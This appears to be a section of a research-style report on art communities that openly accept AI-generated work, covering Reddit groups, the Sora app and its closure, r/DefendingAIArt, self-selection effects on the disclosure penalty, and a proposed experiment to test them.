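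Bans still make sense where people come specifically for human work. The buyers in that community objected less to AI itself than to artists misrepresenting the time and effort behind a drawing, and a filter does little for someone who has already paid for a commission. The case for a ban is weaker on a general art site, where many users want AI pictures or don't mind them. Pixiv's policies fit this difference fairly well, since it allows AI work on the main site, where people browse, but banned it from Fanbox, where they pay to support an artist.

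## What changes in communities that openly accept AI work?

Most art communities with a rule on AI ban it, but a few make AI use a condition of entry. In those groups an AI label gives members no new information, and they judge one another on prompts, technique and choice of tool. Acceptance may remove the disclosure penalty, but people who dislike AI art rarely join these groups, and the evidence can't yet separate the effect of who joins from the effect of the group on its members.

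### Groups built around AI images

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of three Reddit communities that openly accept AI work. r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI, r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, and r/midjourney accepts only images made with Midjourney. Such communities are rare, and none of the 57 art communities that Matatov and colleagues studied explicitly allowed AI art. The moderators of r/twinpeaks found that a permissive rule doesn't guarantee acceptance.

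If, hypothetically, one picture in five on an ordinary art site were AI-made, a reliable AI label would raise a viewer's estimate that AI made a particular picture from 20% to nearly 100%. On r/aianimeart, the estimate is close to 100% before anyone reads a label, so the label can't lower expectations. Instead, it shows that the post belongs there, as "hand-drawn" does on a site for human work. Hand-drawn pictures are against the rules on r/aianimeart. r/midjourney also prohibits AI images from other generators, so the name of the tool is the detail that matters there.

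The rule on r/aiArt also fits this reading. Elsewhere on Reddit, asking whether someone used AI is usually an accusation, but in a group for AI art the answer is nearly always yes and the question can only annoy people. Liu and colleagues don't report the moderators' reasons, though, and the rules don't show what members feel. Someone could follow every rule on r/aianimeart and still think its pictures are worse than hand-drawn anime.

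### Prompts, feedback and roles

Liu and colleagues collected 122,506 posts about AI from 80 creative subreddits, written between April 2022 and February 2025. They closely read a random sample of conversations, 810 of which were about AI.

| Subject of the conversation | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tools | 46.0% | Keeping a face consistent between images, fixing an error message |
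| What AI can and can't do | 15.4% | Prompts that defeat a chatbot, garbled lettering in logos |
| Ethics | 11.5% | Jobs, copyright, bias |
| Sharing knowledge | 9.9% | Tutorials, descriptions of a working method, critique |

The remaining 17% or so showed off AI output, passed on industry news or promoted something. The 80 subreddits include groups for watercolour and printmaking as well as r/aiArt, so the table isn't limited to AI-welcoming communities. Liu and colleagues found that 59% of conversations in groups devoted to an AI tool, such as r/StableDiffusion, were about using tools, compared with 43% in general creative groups.

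About three quarters of the conversations about tools were requests for help. Only 20 conversations presented a prompt as an example to learn from, 27 asked for help with a prompt, and 19 of the knowledge-sharing conversations asked for critique of a work. Together these made up 8% of the sample. People share prompts more often than these counts suggest, because in some groups an automated comment asks anyone who posts an AI image to reply with the prompt they used. No platform label requires that much detail. Members of these groups take AI use for granted and want to know how the poster got the result.

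For the most committed users, the prompt can be part of the work. For *The Prompt Artists*, Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) interviewed, observed and surveyed prolific users of image generators. These artists treated a prompt and its image as a single piece, and some wrote templates with gaps for other people to fill in. The community prized unusual results, so some artists searched for specialised vocabulary, for instance in architecture blogs. The community therefore still seems to reward effort, which viewers in the TikTok experiments found lacking in AI posts, but it looks for that effort in the choice of words instead of the drawing.

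Midjourney grew up on the chat service Discord, where members can generate images in the chat itself. According to *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), communities like this one are good places for beginners because they can learn from the prompts that others share. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes the roles that members take on:

- Innovators introduce new techniques.
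- Porters turn the innovators' code into notebooks that other people can run.
- Conservators keep old code from disappearing.
- Service providers build tools and guides on top of it.

Liu and colleagues cite these roles as a finding about Midjourney's Discord, but the 2022 work describes the wider community, including people on Reddit and Twitter. The roles also suit open-source code better than a commercial product like Midjourney, which users don't need to port. They probably describe the enthusiasts of 2022 better than the average member today.

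Members don't always share their prompts. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) draws partly on three months of participation in the AI art community on Twitter, where some people posted their prompts freely and others kept them secret, especially if they sold their images.

### Authenticity and ownership on Sora

Sora was an OpenAI app for making, watching and "remixing" AI-generated videos. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments under 41 Sora videos to see how people judge authenticity when all the videos are AI-generated.

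Commenters on Sora checked whether water splashed properly in the videos and whether shadows moved with the camera. They praised convincing videos and responded to unconvincing ones with remarks such as "Ducks don't have hands." Realism makes a fake dangerous in a news post, but on Sora it was a sign of skill. Some commenters wished they could come up with such ideas themselves.

Even so, several people wrote that they had forgotten for a moment that they were watching AI. Viewers can evidently know that an app contains only AI videos and still lose sight of it while watching one. Others worried that older relatives or Facebook users would believe a video once someone removed the watermark and shared it outside the app. An AI label may add little inside such an app, but a video needs one when someone posts it elsewhere.

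Doubts about authenticity also moved from the videos to the commenters, who suspected one another of being bots, partly because their replies were so alike. The parasocial problem extended to the comments, where people who didn't mind that a machine had made the video still seemed to want to talk to other humans.

Some users advised others not to post their prompts because people would steal them, and some accused others of copying a prompt or remixing a video without credit, although the app encouraged remixing. Artists' complaints about AI training are similar, since they also object that someone used their creative work without permission or credit.

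Shen, Bhatta and colleagues argue that prompts matter more for video than for text, because a writer can revise a chatbot's draft but it is hard to change what happens inside a generated scene. They suggest that a platform could let people remix a video without revealing its prompt and pay the original creator, much as musicians earn royalties. They probably overstate the importance of the prompt. Some commenters asked how to stitch clips together or add their own voice, so creators also make choices after generating a scene.

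The study can't show how common any of these attitudes were, because the researchers left out very short comments and looked for threads that were rich in ethical concerns or user practices. They also didn't compare responses to the same videos on an ordinary platform, so their results can't show whether there was a disclosure penalty.

### What happened to the AI-only feeds

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, as it announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and the app soon reached the top of the US App Store charts. New downloads fell by 32% between November and December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*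 (2026).

Sora may return, but as a professional tool and no longer as a place to watch videos. In October 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarised a report from the technology publication The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, which would sell it to film-makers.

Meta has a similar feed called Vibes, where it says users can post only AI-generated videos and other people can remix them. In early 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app and reported that people had generated three times as much content in its Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today (2026) points out that Vibes launched only in September 2025, so people had no simple way to make such videos in the Meta AI app in late 2024.

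Sora's decline is poor evidence that people tire of labelled AI work. New apps often lose users after the initial excitement, and OpenAI said it was closing Sora to focus its efforts as demand for computing power grew. Still, Sora's audience did not keep growing even though its feed had no human work to compete with the AI videos, so viewers' reluctance may not come only from comparing AI posts with human ones.

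### r/DefendingAIArt and its critics

Some AI-welcoming communities formed in response to hostility elsewhere. QOSHE's *Inside the heated subreddit where AI-generated art is celebrated over ‘pencil slop’* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, describes two related subreddits. r/AIWars hosts debate between supporters and critics of AI art, while r/DefendingAIArt bans it. Members of r/DefendingAIArt go there to defend AI art rather than share their own. Its most popular posts include memes about not caring where a picture came from and posts by people who tricked critics into calling human work AI-generated.

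Critics object that developers trained image models on artists' work without permission. In response, a pinned infographic compares training to looking at a finished picture and learning from it, which artists do every day for free. Another pinned post lists court cases in which judges dismissed copyright claims against AI companies. The analogy addresses the charge of copying but not the difference in scale, since no human student can learn from millions of pictures and then supply millions of customers. The list is deliberately one-sided, and a court can dismiss a claim without deciding whether training is fair.

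Critics also argue that AI takes work from artists. Supporters tend to reply that it is a creative tool that lets people without time or training make the images they imagine. Both can be right. Pixiv's illustrators lost bookmarks to AI work, which makes it harder for them to find paying customers, though bookmarks aren't income themselves. The benefit to new creators doesn't compensate those illustrators.

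Another objection is that a group without debate cuts its members off from criticism. The group's rules present the ban on debate as a way to let members speak freely, and anyone who wants an argument can go to r/AIWars. The rules are a fair reply, though the article doesn't show how many members use both groups. Mockery of AI art is common on social media, and a hobby group has no duty to host it. But the ban also makes the group a bad place to learn whether people have come to accept AI art, because nobody can post disagreement there.

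The tricks on critics show that people who claim to recognise AI art often can't, but they don't show that origin is irrelevant. Dutton's sped-up piano recording didn't show that either.

### Does acceptance remove the penalty?

The penalty for AI work is probably smaller in communities that welcome it. In experiments, the penalty grows when people compare AI work directly with human work, and an AI-only group offers no such comparison. Expectations also seem to matter, since AI assistance hurt stock images less than expressive art in Messer's study.

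But comparing posts won't reveal any remaining penalty in a group where everything is AI-made. If members valued every picture slightly less because a machine made it, all posts would lose equally and the best would still get the most votes. Friendly comments in r/aiArt are therefore compatible with both a full penalty and none.

The bigger difficulty is self-selection. People who view AI favourably mark down AI-labelled paintings less, as Bellaiche and colleagues found. If such people make up most of a group, its penalty will be small even if the group has no influence on anyone. Any gap between members and the public has two parts:

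difference in penalty = (public on an ordinary site − members on an ordinary site) + (members on an ordinary site − members in their group)

In an invented example, an AI label lowers the public's ratings of art by 0.24 standard deviations on an ordinary art site. Among members of an AI art group, it lowers them by 0.06 on that site and 0.02 in their own group. A researcher who compared the public on the site with members in their group would attribute the whole difference of 0.22 to the community, but 0.18 of it comes from who the members are and only 0.04 from where they see the art.

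Even the 0.18 is ambiguous, because some members may have joined as sceptics and changed their minds. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Confrontation or Acceptance*, interviewed 20 first-year art students, most of whom had at first thought that AI tools infringed copyright, made poor work and couldn't produce real art. Their opinion of AI tended to rise when they tried it, fall when it couldn't do what they wanted, and rise again if they kept using it. Some became less critical without using it much more, perhaps because they had come to see AI as unavoidable.

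This makes it plausible that a community could change its members' tastes, but it doesn't show that any has. The students described their own past opinions, and Zhang and Li acknowledge that people who dislike AI were less likely to take part. The questions were also about AI as a working tool, and a student who is glad to have AI build a 3D model may still prefer a hand-painted portrait.

The experiments described above varied the label, its wording, the picture and the story behind it, but none showed people the same labelled picture both in a community that welcomes AI and in one that doesn't. The claim that acceptance removes the disclosure penalty is therefore a reasonable guess that hasn't been tested directly.

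### An experiment that would decide it

A good test would use two versions of a mock art site with the same pictures and layout. In one version, the rules and comments would welcome both AI and hand-made work, and in the other they wouldn't mention AI. The welcoming version has to allow both kinds because people on an AI-only site would assume that unlabelled pictures were AI-made too.

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version, and show the pictures either with an AI label or with none. Half the participants would be regular members of AI art groups and half ordinary users of art sites. The effect of the setting is then

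(rating without label − rating with label, neutral site) − (rating without label − rating with label, welcoming site)

If the penalty is 0.24 on the neutral site and zero on the welcoming one, the difference between the sites is 0.24. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 545 people in each of the four combinations of site and label, or roughly 2,200 in all. That is twice as many per group as an ordinary label experiment needs, because the calculation subtracts one uncertain difference from another. If the welcoming site only halves the penalty, the total rises to about 8,700. Testing members and ordinary users separately would take that many of each, and finding thousands of willing members would be hard.

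Participants should rate the pictures privately and also be able to like them publicly, because a community might change what people are willing to show without changing what they enjoy. In that case, labelled pictures would get more public likes on a site that welcomes AI work, but their private ratings would stay the same.

A few minutes on an imitation site can't reproduce months of membership, so a longer trial would also be needed. Researchers could randomly invite people with no strong view of AI to spend two months in either a real AI art group or a group for hand-drawn work. Everyone would then rate the same labelled and unlabelled pictures on a neutral site. The analysis should include everyone invited, even those who left early, because people who disliked AI art would be the first to leave the AI group, and excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.
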